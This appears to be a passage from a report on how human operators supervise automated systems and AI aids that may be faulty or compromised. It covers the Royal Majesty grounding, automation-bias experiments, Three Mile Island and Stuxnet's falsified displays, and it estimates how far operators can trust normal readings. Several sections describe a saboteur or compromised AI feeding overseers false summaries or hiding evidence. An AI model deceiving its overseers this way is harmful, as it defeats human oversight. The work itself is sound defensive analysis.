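Random checks are better against attacks shorter than the regular interval, but worse against the three-hour attack, because random gaps are sometimes longer than three hours. An attack that continues until somebody finds it would last 2 hours on average under random checks, the same as under a regular schedule that the intruder knows. Regular checks are reasonable if engineers can show that nobody could do serious harm between them.

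Operators who check at random times still need to check often. If their checks are 20 hours apart on average, they have only about a 5% chance of catching a one-hour attack. For a 90% chance, they would need to check about every 26 minutes on average. They would have to set the interval based on the shortest attack that could do serious harm.

All of these figures assume an independent check, since looking at a falsified gauge more often only shows the same false number again.

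### The Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground because of an accidental fault, but its officers faced the same difficulty as operators of a compromised system, since the display they relied on was wrong. The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about midday on 9 June 1995. About 52 minutes later, a cable had separated from its satellite navigation antenna enough to cut off the signal, according to a letter from the US accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its speed and heading.

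The autopilot was not programmed to detect the switch, so it kept following the estimated positions and stopped correcting for wind, current and sea, which pushed the ship west-south-west. The next night the ship ran aground on Rose and Crown Shoal, about 10 miles east of Nantucket. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) puts the grounding about 17 miles from where the watch officers thought they were. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

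Two alarms might have prevented the grounding. The autopilot could warn when positions differed by more than 200 metres, according to NTSB (1995), an earlier letter. The ship drifted by about half a mile an hour on average, so it would have passed that limit in roughly a quarter of an hour. But the receiver was by then sending positions based on dead reckoning, so the alarm had no true satellite position to use. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* reports that the other alarm, which measured the depth of water under the keel, was still set to 0 metres when it should have been reset to 3 on leaving Bermuda. At the correct setting, it would have sounded as the ship crossed two earlier shoals.

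The bridge also had an independent way to check the satellite receiver. Ladkin, Sanders and Stuphorn (2003), who analysed the accident's causes from the investigators' report, list a receiver for Loran-C, a navigation system that used radio stations on land. The checking formula gives a rough idea of how often the officers should have compared the two receivers. Suppose a comparison took $2 worth of an officer's time and the satellite receiver failed once in 100,000 hours. The failure lasted about 33 and a half hours (Lee and See give 24), so the $7 million loss works out at roughly $210,000 per undetected hour. The best interval between comparisons would then be about an hour and twenty minutes.

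This is crude, because drifting does no harm in deep water, and the $2 and the failure rate are invented. But even a much less demanding standard would have been enough. After four hours at the average rate of drift, the error would have been about two miles, and it kept growing. The officers evidently made no effective comparison with an independent position for more than a day, which was too little checking on any reasonable assumptions.

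"Complacency" still leaves out much of what went wrong. It suggests that the officers seldom looked at their instruments, but checking the satellite position every few minutes would not have helped them. Professional Mariner reports that the Safety Board's probable cause included the watch officers' over-reliance on the automated bridge. The Board's 1997 letter also lists as contributing factors inadequate international standards for training officers and for designing, installing and testing such bridges. This supports Moray and Inagaki's point about system design. If the autopilot had warned the officers when it lost the satellite position, they would have known when they needed to check.

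### Watching the road and still crashing

If complacency is a failure to look, getting people to look should prevent accidents. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a test-track study involving Volvo Cars, tested this in three experiments with 106 drivers, who supervised a highly reliable automated car. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the drivers had to respond themselves.

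Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed, and all 21 had their eyes on the object. Ljung Aust (2020), in *How do we know the driver is in the loop*, a Volvo Cars presentation, gives the same counts of 21 drivers who crashed and 55 who did not. Reminders to supervise the car kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented the crashes. The paper attributes the crashes to drivers seeing the object but not understanding that they needed to act.

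The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses the study as an example of people trusting machines even after warnings. That is fair, but the column does not mention where the drivers were looking. A reader might assume the drivers had stopped paying attention to the road and that a camera tracking their eyes would solve the problem.

The result also limits what the 1993 experiment can explain. In that experiment, people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, yet more than a quarter of these drivers crashed with their eyes on the danger. One likely reason for the difference is that the software in the simulation kept missing faults, so participants knew they would have to intervene, whereas the drivers had just spent half an hour with a car that rarely required them to. The driving study shows that people can look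 at a danger and still fail to respond to it. The drivers' attention may have been elsewhere, since a person can look straight at something while thinking about something else.

Knowing when automation is likely to fail seems to help operators. *Driver Gaze Behaviour* (DeGuzman, 2019) describes a study of 16 drivers trained to recognise situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked in the 30 seconds before such a failure. They also put their hands on the wheel and took control sooner than they did when a failure was unpredictable. The study was small, and the benefit depended on knowing in advance which situations would cause a failure, whereas an adversary can choose one that the training did not cover.

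## Automation bias, or following wrong advice

Many automated systems also diagnose problems and recommend actions. Automation bias means giving a system's advice, or its silence, more weight than the other available evidence warrants. It can lead to an omission error, where the operator fails to act because the system gave no prompt, or a commission error, where the operator follows wrong advice. Someone who controlled the system could try to cause either error by silencing an alarm or recommending a harmful action.

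In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka uses a scenario that shows how automation bias differs from complacency. The pilot of a twin-engine aircraft hears a bang and smells smoke. The flight computer displays a message that engine 1 is on fire and recommends shutting it down, but the gauges show engine 1 running normally and engine 2 failing. If the pilot shuts down engine 1 without looking at the gauges, complacency, or checking too little, is enough to explain the mistake. If the pilot reads the gauges, sees that they contradict the computer and shuts down engine 1 anyway, the mistake is automation bias without complacency, provided the gauges deserved at least as much weight as the computer.

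Researchers do not all define the term this way. In the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Christopher Wickens uses "automation bias" for people who do what the automation recommends without looking at the data behind it. Skitka's definition also includes people who look at the data and follow the aid anyway. The wider definition is more useful here, because a reminder to look at the gauges can't help a pilot who has already looked.

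### Students with an imperfect aid

Skitka's first experiment tested whether an aid makes people miss things they would otherwise notice. Eighty undergraduates flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

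| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses among the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The difference is about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Skitka's text gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but the averages work out to 59%, and only 59% fits the group's total score. Any key press counted as noticing an event, so these figures don't show whether students knew the right response.

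The aided students also followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student made no commission errors, and 23% followed all six wrong instructions.

They did this without thinking especially well of the aid. It announced 94% of events, but on average they believed it announced 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. These estimates suggest that they trusted the aid too little, yet they relied on it too much. Their feelings about responsibility predicted their behaviour better. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors and 0.44 for omission errors. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions followed fewer wrong instructions, but they may have thought so because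 they had caught more of its mistakes.

The students had two five-minute practice flights and nothing at stake beyond course credit, and they were busy with the joystick. Professionals have more practice and more to lose, but they make these errors too. In one flight simulation, every pilot who received a false alert with an instruction to shut down an engine shut it down. In interviews, the same pilots said they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce it to idle.

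### A second person, a warning and responsibility

In Skitka's second experiment, with 144 students, 48 pairs did no better than 48 people working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. The result is relevant to cockpits and control rooms, where there is usually more than one person and a colleague might be expected to catch what the operator misses.

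In each pair, only the pilot used the joystick and buttons. The co-pilot was supposed to help monitor the displays, but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, which imitated a real co-pilot's other duties. The result is therefore weak evidence about a second person whose only task is to check. Skitka reports that two-person crews of pilots also showed automation bias in a simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center, although it included no solo pilots for comparison.

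The same experiment varied what the students were told beforehand. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map followed an average of 3.84 wrong instructions. Those who were told they must verify followed 3.31, and those who were also taught about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them followed 2.59. Only this last group did significantly better than the first, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also report in their journal article that the training did not reduce omission errors, which happen when the aid gives no instruction and so nothing on it prompts the student to check.

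In this study, training removed about a third of the commission errors, but even the students who knew about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is too strong if it means that training has no effect.

Managers often try to make operators more careful by holding them responsible for the result. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this on professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits, who flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this link only in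 a post hoc analysis, and it does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking, because conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both.

Two other results suggest that telling people they are responsible has little effect. In *The effects of automation-induced complacency on fault diagnosis and management performance*, Clegg, Vieane and colleagues (2014) gave people running a simulated process instructions that stressed engagement and accountability to different degrees. Performance fell sharply when the diagnostic aid first failed, with few differences between the groups. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not stop an AI tool from misleading them. However, accountability has reduced automation bias in people who had to answer for their overall performance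 or the accuracy of their decisions, which is a stronger demand than a general reminder that they are in charge.

The human operator may also take undue blame when the whole system malfunctions. The Straits Times quotes the academic Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

### Wrong advice and missing advice

Skitka's students saw the aid fail repeatedly, but some operators have only ever seen their aid be right, including those targeted by a saboteur who waits before interfering. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, studied the first failure after a run of perfect performance. Their participants diagnosed faults in a simulated environmental control process. Some had no aid. The others worked through several trials with an aid that was always correct. Then, without warning,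 it gave one group no advice and the other group wrong advice.

While the aid was correct, people who had it diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with a lower workload. All three got worse when it failed. People whose advice disappeared took longer to diagnose faults and became somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Wickens and colleagues attribute the effect of missing advice to complacency and the effect of wrong advice to automation bias, and conclude that automation bias is the bigger problem in aids of this kind.

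Earlier research on alarms had pointed the other way, with false alarms causing more trouble between people and automation than missed events. But false alarms do harm differently from wrong diagnoses, though both are incorrect outputs. False alarms teach people to ignore the alarm, whereas a wrong diagnosis that follows a series of correct ones gives people no reason to ignore it and spares them the work of making their own. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice also did not keep people's expectations of the two errors equal. The experiment avoided this problem by using the first failure, which nobody expected.

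The result does not apply to all silent failures. An operator who expects a diagnosis can notice that it is missing and start diagnosing the problem. FirstEnergy's operators had no such clue when their alarm software stalled. A saboteur would probably do more harm by changing a diagnostic aid's advice than by removing it, but with an alarm system, removing the alarms may be enough.

Wrong advice may also do more damage when the aid does more of the work. In his slides, Wickens compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. Based on a combined analysis of earlier studies, he argues that more automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder that fits this pattern, in which pilots had to deal with ice on either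 the wings or the tail. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greater with the aid that recommended a response.

Manzey and colleagues expected the same result in their own first experiment, with 56 engineering students. They compared an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended repairs, and one that carried out the repairs once the student agreed. Complacency and automation bias appeared with all three, to a similar degree. Each of the four groups, including one without an aid, had about 14 students, so the experiment may have missed a moderate difference. It still suggests that limiting an aid to diagnosis may not protect the operator from a false diagnosis.

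### Attention and its limits as an explanation

In their 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey present a model in which the person, the situation and the automation together determine how much attention an operator gives the underlying readings. The same lack of attention can lead an operator monitoring a process to miss a failure, and an operator using a decision aid to accept its advice without checking it against the readings.

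Experience affects whether operators check advice. If an operator skips a check and the advice proves sound, the operator has less reason to check next time. A failure has the opposite effect, and in their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of an aid had stronger effects than good experience. But the operator has to notice the failure, and a saboteur can prevent that by concealing the result.

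Manzey's research group tested the role of attention by recording what people looked at. Participants supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When a valve blocked or leaked, or a sensor failed, an alarm came on and the aid displayed a diagnosis. Each reading that could confirm the diagnosis stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Most diagnoses took two to four readings to confirm, and the computer recorded whether participants had opened them all. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 21% of participants followed it in one study and 75% in another. Most of those who followed it had not opened all the necessary readings. People who had never seen the aid fail were especially likely to skip the checks.

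Skitka came to a similar conclusion by a different method. She gave 70 students the scenario of the two engines on paper, with the computer and the gauges in open disagreement, and told them how often each source was right. Each student made 18 choices, with varying reliability figures and distances to the nearest airport. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally chose the more reliable source and showed no significant preference when the two were equally reliable. Another 69 students judged a scenario about an overheating car, and their average was −0.01. Skitka inferred that people make commission errors because they don't check the other evidence, not because they see it and discount it.

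This inference goes further than the scenarios allow. The students had no joystick to handle, and they knew exactly how reliable both sources were, which almost no operator does. They could not overlook the contradiction, because the experimenters made sure they understood it before choosing. The experiment shows that people can weigh a computer's advice fairly under these conditions, but a pilot with a smoking engine might not. The average also hid the fact that many students leaned moderately towards the computer and many others towards the gauges.

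Some people do look and still follow the aid. In the life-support studies, a minority of those who accepted a wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed. Manzey and colleagues conclude that a commission error can arise in any of these ways:

- The operator does not check all the relevant readings.
- The operator understands that a reading contradicts the aid, but decides to believe the aid.
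- The operator looks at the contradictory reading without taking it in.

Attention explains incomplete checking well. It can also explain why operators look at something without taking it in, which is probably what happened to some of the Volvo drivers whose eyes were on the object they hit. But an operator who understands that another source contradicts the aid, and still sides with the aid, has paid attention and judged which source to believe. The model describes this route to a commission error less well than the most common one.

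It is hard to tell afterwards whether an operator discounted a reading or never took it in. The pilots in Sarter and Schroeder's study could feel from the aircraft's movements that the aid was wrong, but followed it anyway. They may have overruled the sensation or barely noticed it. Asking pilots is unreliable, because Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots describing their decisions tended to "remember" cues they would have expected but that had not been there. A pilot asked why they shut down an engine may therefore sincerely report a confirming gauge reading that never existed. A better test would be to ask operators what a reading showed immediately after they open it. Without such a measure, anyone can attribute any commission error to attention, which makes the model impossible to refute.

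The remedy depends on why operators follow wrong advice. Operators who skip checks need time, or readings that are easier to reach. Operators who look at a reading but don't notice that it contradicts the advice may not benefit from more time with the same display, but a display that marks the contradiction might help. Operators who understand a reading but discount it need better information about how reliable each source is. Skitka's students had that information on paper.

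### Advice from AI

The aids in these experiments gave short diagnoses and instructions, while an AI built on a language model can write out its reasoning, answer questions and summarise the evidence. A user can respond with "cognitive surrender", a term two academics at the Wharton business school introduced in February 2026. The Straits Times quotes their definition, in which a person "relinquishes cognitive control and adopts the AI's judgment as their own".

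This definition is broader than automation bias in one respect, because it doesn't require the AI to be wrong or the other evidence to deserve more weight. Somebody who accepts an AI's correct answer without thinking has surrendered by this definition. That breadth is useful when a system may be compromised, because it also covers operators who accept everything from an AI that has so far been honest. But the term doesn't specify how the person came to accept the AI's answer. It could cover an operator who never opened the logs as well as one who read them and let the AI's account replace their own.

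Some companies rely on experienced staff to prevent this. Amazon has reportedly required junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI, according to The Straits Times. Skitka's results with pairs are a reason for caution, because a second person didn't help when both relied on the same aid and the second was busy with other work. A senior engineer would be a better safeguard than Skitka's co-pilots if they had enough time and tested the change separately, but not if they only read the AI's summary before approving it.

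An AI that summarises evidence may also leave the operator with nothing to compare its advice against. Skitka's students always had accurate gauges on the same screen. If an operator sees the logs only through the AI's summary, accepting a false summary is not automation bias, because the operator had no other evidence to underweight. Telling that operator to be less biased would not help, because what they need is access to the logs.

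### When following the aid is reasonable

The aid in Skitka's study gave wrong instructions or none on 12% of events, but students still did better with it than without it. It prevented about 11 mistakes by the average student on the events it got right and caused about six on the others, counting both omission and commission errors. This estimate assumes that students without the aid correctly handled the six events on which it gave wrong instructions, as their totals imply. Overall, students with the aid handled five more events in 100 correctly. If students had relied on a worse aid to the same extent, it would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events.

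These figures treat every mistake as equally bad. The aid would also have done more harm than good if the mistakes it caused were, on average, more than about 1.8 times as harmful as the ones it prevented. Accidental failures are unlikely to cluster on the most important events enough to pass that threshold, but a saboteur would deliberately concentrate them there. An aid that was right about almost everything else could then still be worse than having no aid.

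In medicine the benefit can be larger. BrainFacts reports a 2023 study in which help from an AI raised 40 clinicians' accuracy at finding torn knee ligaments on scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias, so the bias lowered accuracy by a little under two percentage points, compared with the AI's overall improvement of about nine. A clinician who refused to use the AI for fear of automation bias would have made more mistakes overall. Ideally, clinicians would defer only when the AI is right, but they would not need the AI if they could always tell.

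Suppose an aid and an independent gauge disagree about which of two answers is correct, and both answers were equally likely at the outset. The aid is right with probability *a*, the gauge with probability *g*, and their accidental errors are unrelated. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the operator should follow the aid whenever *a* is greater than *g*. Skitka's students broadly kept to this rule on paper.

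Now suppose there is also a probability *c* that somebody has compromised the aid and is using it to give a wrong answer on this occasion. The aid is then right only with probability *a*(1 − *c*), so the operator should follow it only if

*a*(1 − *c*) > *g*

or, put another way, if *c* is less than 1 − *g*/*a*. The next table takes an aid that is right 99% of the time when nobody has tampered with it.

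| How often the independent gauge is right | Follow the aid if the chance of a deliberate wrong answer is below |
|---|---|
| 60% | 39% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 98% | 1% |

An operator whose only alternative is little better than a guess should follow the aid despite considerable doubt about it. If the operator has a gauge that is nearly as good as the aid, even a slight suspicion of the aid is enough reason to follow the gauge instead. That suspicion should be strongest when a wrong answer would do serious damage, so that is when the operator has the most reason to prefer the gauge.

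The calculation applies only when the two sources disagree and the saboteur has no control over the gauge.

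## Why a normal reading can mislead

An operator who sees a normal value has little reason to check a second source. When that value is false, the operator often doesn't see the disagreement between sources that would have shown there was something to resolve.

When an alarm sounds, operators look at related instruments or phone a colleague in the plant, which usually shows whether the alarm was false. A normal reading gives them no reason to start checking, or to continue, so a false one can go unnoticed until something happens outside the display. FirstEnergy's operators took more than 90 minutes to doubt their silent alarms, and the Royal Majesty's officers trusted a wrong position for more than a day.

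The same asymmetry affects plans for dealing with cyber-attacks. *Possible countermeasures for protection against industrial incidents caused by cyber-attacks* (Baldissone, Murè and colleagues, 2025) calls the control room operator the last line of defence in a chemical plant. It expects the operator to notice a departure from normal operation, then work out whether a fault or an attack caused it, and then help computer staff find out how much of the control system is compromised. A false-normal reading hides the departure, so the operator never begins these steps.

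An attacker has reason to falsify a display, because operators who see a normal reading may believe they don't need to intervene. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, Murchison and Bruneau, 2019) argues that an attack can succeed only if the operators believe this. That is too strong as a general rule, since an attack might also work faster than anyone could respond, or overwhelm the operators with false alarms.

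An abnormal reading usually starts an inquiry and a normal one usually ends it, but there are exceptions. Operators who have seen many false alarms may dismiss the next alarm without checking. A normal reading can also start an inquiry if the operator expected something else, for example when a tank is filling but its level reading isn't rising. More precisely, an inquiry ends when a reading matches what the operator expects, which in routine operation is nearly always a normal reading.

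### The valve light at Three Mile Island

During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened correctly to release pressure from the reactor's cooling system, but it stuck open when the pressure fell. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the valve's indicator light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed, and they did not heed other indications that it hadn't.

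The light correctly showed the command sent to the valve, but the operators read it as showing the valve's position. Because the light depended only on the command, it looked the same whether the valve closed or stuck open, and so gave no evidence of which had happened. The plant had added the light after the valve stuck open a year earlier, as the President's Commission also found, but the light could not have revealed a repeat of that failure.

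The operators' belief about the valve affected how they read their other instruments. Emergency pumps had automatically started forcing water into the reactor. But the operators had learned from training and experience to keep the water at a set level in the pressuriser, a vessel that regulates the system's pressure. They feared that the whole system was filling with water, so they cut the emergency flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods, which severely damaged it. The commission concluded that the full flow would have prevented this damage even with the valve stuck open.

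A stuck valve could explain both the closed-valve light and the fear of too much water, which had seemed to support each other. In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the level in the pressuriser rose while the pressure fell. The operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps. They escaped serious consequences because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed a second valve, called a block valve, after about 20 minutes. The manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated, but neither told other plants how their operators should respond to the same situation. Three Mile Island's emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not say that coolant would keep escaping until the operators closed the block valve.

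The alarms were little help. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. The printer that recorded alarms ran more than an hour late and jammed at one point, and some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. Operators can investigate an alarm only if they have time, and with so many going off, they may have found a light that appeared to settle one question especially persuasive.

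Other investigators blamed the accident on operator error. The President's Commission agreed that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling running, but held that their error did not explain the fundamental causes. The light supports that view, because even a more careful operator could not have learned from it whether the valve was open.

### Stuxnet and the operators at Natanz

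The Stuxnet malware attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant near Natanz. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed. The malware sabotaged centrifuges while showing operators in the control room normal values.

The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, a New York Times report from June 2012, describes the effect on the plant's staff. Anonymous American, European and Israeli officials said in interviews that centrifuges began to fail in 2008 and that the Iranians could not work out why. One of the people behind the attack said the planners expected the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Another official said the Iranians fired people.

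Unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, the staff at Natanz knew that something was wrong, because they had broken machines to replace, but the normal readings hid the cause. When a centrifuge breaks after its readings were normal, an engineer has reason to suspect the centrifuge and no obvious reason to suspect the control system. The Iranians did consider sabotage, but they apparently looked for it in the machines before they looked for it in the readings. When a few machines failed, they shut down whole groups of 164 and searched all of them, and the inspectors' cameras showed that they also removed centrifuges that had seemed to work well.

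The ordinary failure rate also made the attack harder to notice. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) report in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that up to 10% of these centrifuges could break in a normal year. The plant had a peak of 8,692 installed in November 2009, so its staff might have expected to replace about 220 in three months. They replaced about 1,000 in late 2009 or early 2010, far too many for ordinary wear, but a smaller attack could have passed unnoticed among the usual breakages. Zetter writes in *Countdown to Zero Day* that the failures puzzled the international inspectors who noticed them in January 2010 and, it seems, the technicians replacing the machines.

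The Irish Times reports a rumour at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects the plant, that the Iranians distrusted their instruments so much that they posted people among the machines to radio back what they saw. This is hearsay, but it would have been a sensible independent check, because an intruder in the control system could falsify the screens but not what a person in the hall could see.

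Albright and his co-workers considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the broken centrifuges but could not rule out poor manufacture. They dated the loss of about 1,000 machines to the winter of 2009–10, while the officials in the newspaper report described a loss of nearly 1,000 a few weeks after the malware became public in summer 2010. There may have been two episodes, or one account may have the date wrong. Iran's president admitted problems with only "a limited number of our centrifuges". Neither source quotes anyone who worked in the control room, so the evidence about what the operators believed comes from officials on the attackers' side and from people close to the inspectors.

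### How much one normal reading is worth

The formula for the share of suspicions that are correct can also show how much a normal reading should reassure an operator, if plant faults replace compromised cases and normal readings replace suspicions. In an invented example, the chance of a fault is 1%, and an uncompromised gauge reads normal in 99% of healthy states and 2% of faulty ones. Of 10,000 readings, 100 are taken during a fault, and 2 of those are normal. Of the 9,900 taken when the plant is healthy, 9,801 are normal. The chance of a fault after a normal reading is therefore 2 in 9,803, or about 1 in 4,900. The remaining 197 readings are abnormal, and about half of them reflect a real fault. Operators with this gauge use their time well when they investigate abnormal readings and leave normal ones alone.

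Now suppose that 10% of faults come with falsified readings, which look normal 99% of the time. Of the 100 faults, 10 have falsified readings, and 9.9 of those readings look normal. The other 90 faults produce 1.8 normal readings. In total, 11.7 faults now produce normal readings instead of 2, so the chance of a fault after a normal reading is about 1 in 840.

A normal reading is now almost six times as likely to miss a fault, but the abnormal readings have hardly changed. Their number has fallen from 197 to 187, and the share that indicate a real fault has fallen from 50% to 47%. An operator who judged the gauge by how often its abnormal readings proved correct would see no sign of the falsification.

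### When agreement between displays counts

An operator who doubts one display will often check another. Suppose the second display has its own accidental errors but gets its measurement through the same channel (the sensor, wiring and software that connect the plant to the screen). If it also reads normal, the chance of a fault falls only from about 1 in 840 to about 1 in 990. Nearly all the faults hidden by the first display were hidden because someone had falsified the channel, which makes the second display read normal too.

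More displays on that channel would add almost no information. Even if a hundred of them looked normal, the chance of a fault would still be about 1 in 990. In this example, a falsified display looks normal 99% of the time, as often as an accurate one in a healthy plant, so another normal display cannot help the operator tell them apart. For the same reason, a long record of good performance does not rule out a patient saboteur.

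A normal reading from an independent gauge, which the intruder cannot reach, lowers the chance that the plant has a fault to about 1 in 41,500. The next table gives the chance of a fault after each set of normal readings and shows how it depends on the share of faults that come with falsified readings.

| Share of faults with falsified readings | One normal display | Two normal displays on the same channel | One normal display and a normal independent gauge |
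|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 4,900 | 1 in 243,000 | 1 in 243,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 163,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 840 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 41,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 195 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 9,600 |

In the top row, a second display on the same channel is as good as an independent gauge. Operators who have seen only accidental errors, in displays that fail separately, would have no reason to prefer either. But once even 1% of faults come with falsified readings, the independent gauge leaves about one-seventeenth as much risk as the second display. The top row also understates the shared channel's risk, because displays that share a sensor also share its accidental faults. Buncefield's three high-level alarms failed together when one gauge stuck.

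Agreement between two sources is therefore evidence only to the extent that nobody could falsify both together. Independence is often a matter of degree. If there is a 10% chance that an intruder who falsified the first channel also controls the second gauge, the chance of a problem after two normal readings is about 1 in 8,100, instead of 1 in 41,500 if the two were independent. If the chance of shared control is 50%, the chance of a problem is about 1 in 1,900, which is not much better than with a second screen on the original channel.

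An independent source does not have to be very accurate to be useful. Suppose a colleague goes to inspect the equipment and misses a fault 20% of the time, ten times as often as the gauge does. If the colleague reports that everything is normal, the chance of a fault falls to about 1 in 4,100. That is about a quarter of the lowest chance that any number of screens on the shared channel could achieve.

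Adams and colleagues point out that nuclear plant operators can compare digital screens with analogue dials in the control room and with local displays elsewhere in the plant. Whether these are independent depends on where their measurements come from. A dial connected to the same sensor as the screen would expose tampering with the screen's software, but not with the sensor. The operator needs to know how each reading reaches the panel, which may not be obvious from the panel.

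Disagreement between readings is also stronger evidence of a fault when someone may have falsified one of them. In the main example, if the first display reads normal and the independent gauge reads abnormal, the chance of a fault is about 1 in 10, compared with about 1 in 50 if nobody ever falsified readings. An operator used to accidental errors may blame a bad gauge and would usually be right, but a 10% chance of a concealed fault is too high to ignore in most plants.

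### Running a plant on readings that may be false

An experienced operator might object that nobody can run a plant while doubting its normal readings. About 98% of the readings in the example are normal. An operator who investigated each one as if it were an alarm would need about 840 investigations to find one hidden fault, whereas about half of all alarms reveal a real fault. The plant would stop constantly, and the operator would have no time left for the alarms. At Natanz, the staff shut down 164 machines because a few had failed, which suggests how disruptive general distrust can become.

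This is a good argument against rejecting normal readings, but the calculation only shows that the operator should give them less weight. A chance of 1 in 840 is still much better than the 1 in 100 the operator started with. For most routine decisions, the difference between 1 in 840 and 1 in 4,900 will not matter.

The possibility of falsified readings matters for decisions that need more certainty. Suppose an operator should start a dangerous transfer only if the chance of a fault is below 1 in 4,000. If nobody falsifies readings, one normal reading is enough. If 10% of faults come with falsified readings, no number of normal readings on the same channel is enough, but one from an independent gauge is more than enough. The operator can therefore keep working normally and save the independent check for the few steps where a concealed fault would do serious harm.

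Checking every normal reading in the example against the independent gauge would take about 9,800 comparisons and find 11.5 of the 11.7 hidden faults. Leaving aside the time spent on about 98 false discrepancies, this is justified only if finding an average hidden fault is worth more than the effort of about 860 comparisons. With a second display on the same channel, the threshold is about 5,300 comparisons. An operator with limited time would find about six times as many hidden faults per comparison by using the independent gauge.

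Automatic safety systems also help operators. *Investigating Cyber Threats in a Nuclear Power Plant* (Adams, 2019) describes a small simulator study in which these systems intervened in some of the false-display scenarios. A plant with such systems can tolerate more undetected false readings than one that depends on the operator alone, as long as the systems do not take their measurements from the falsified channel.

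## What pilots and reactor operators did when readings were falsified

Researchers have tested reactor operators, airline pilots and student pilots in simulators that showed them false readings. Sandia National Laboratories' *Enhancing Power Plant Safety through Coupling Plant Simulators to Cyber Digital Architecture* (2018) distinguishes between whether operators in such tests recognise that their indicators are wrong and whether they keep the plant safe. Operators can do one without the other, and in several of these studies they acted safely without realising that anyone had interfered.

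### A reactor crew with false-normal readings

Adams and colleagues worked with two licensed operators, who had 60 years' experience between them, in a full-scale simulated control room at Idaho National Laboratory. One acted as supervisor, choosing procedures and reading out the steps, while the other checked the plant and worked the controls. They completed ten scenarios over three days. In some, the reactor lost cooling water through a relief valve that had stuck open, as at Three Mile Island. In others, it lost water through two valves that should have stayed shut. The crew faced each fault once with true readings and twice with readings falsified to look normal. The other scenarios had unrelated malfunctions, which kept the crew from learning what to expect.

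The plant stayed safe, with enough cooling for the core every time, and the false readings didn't significantly change the crew's workload or how they rated their own performance. The researchers had expected false readings to worsen all three. For one fault, the crew rated their workload higher with true readings, probably because they did that scenario first and were still struggling to find the right panels.

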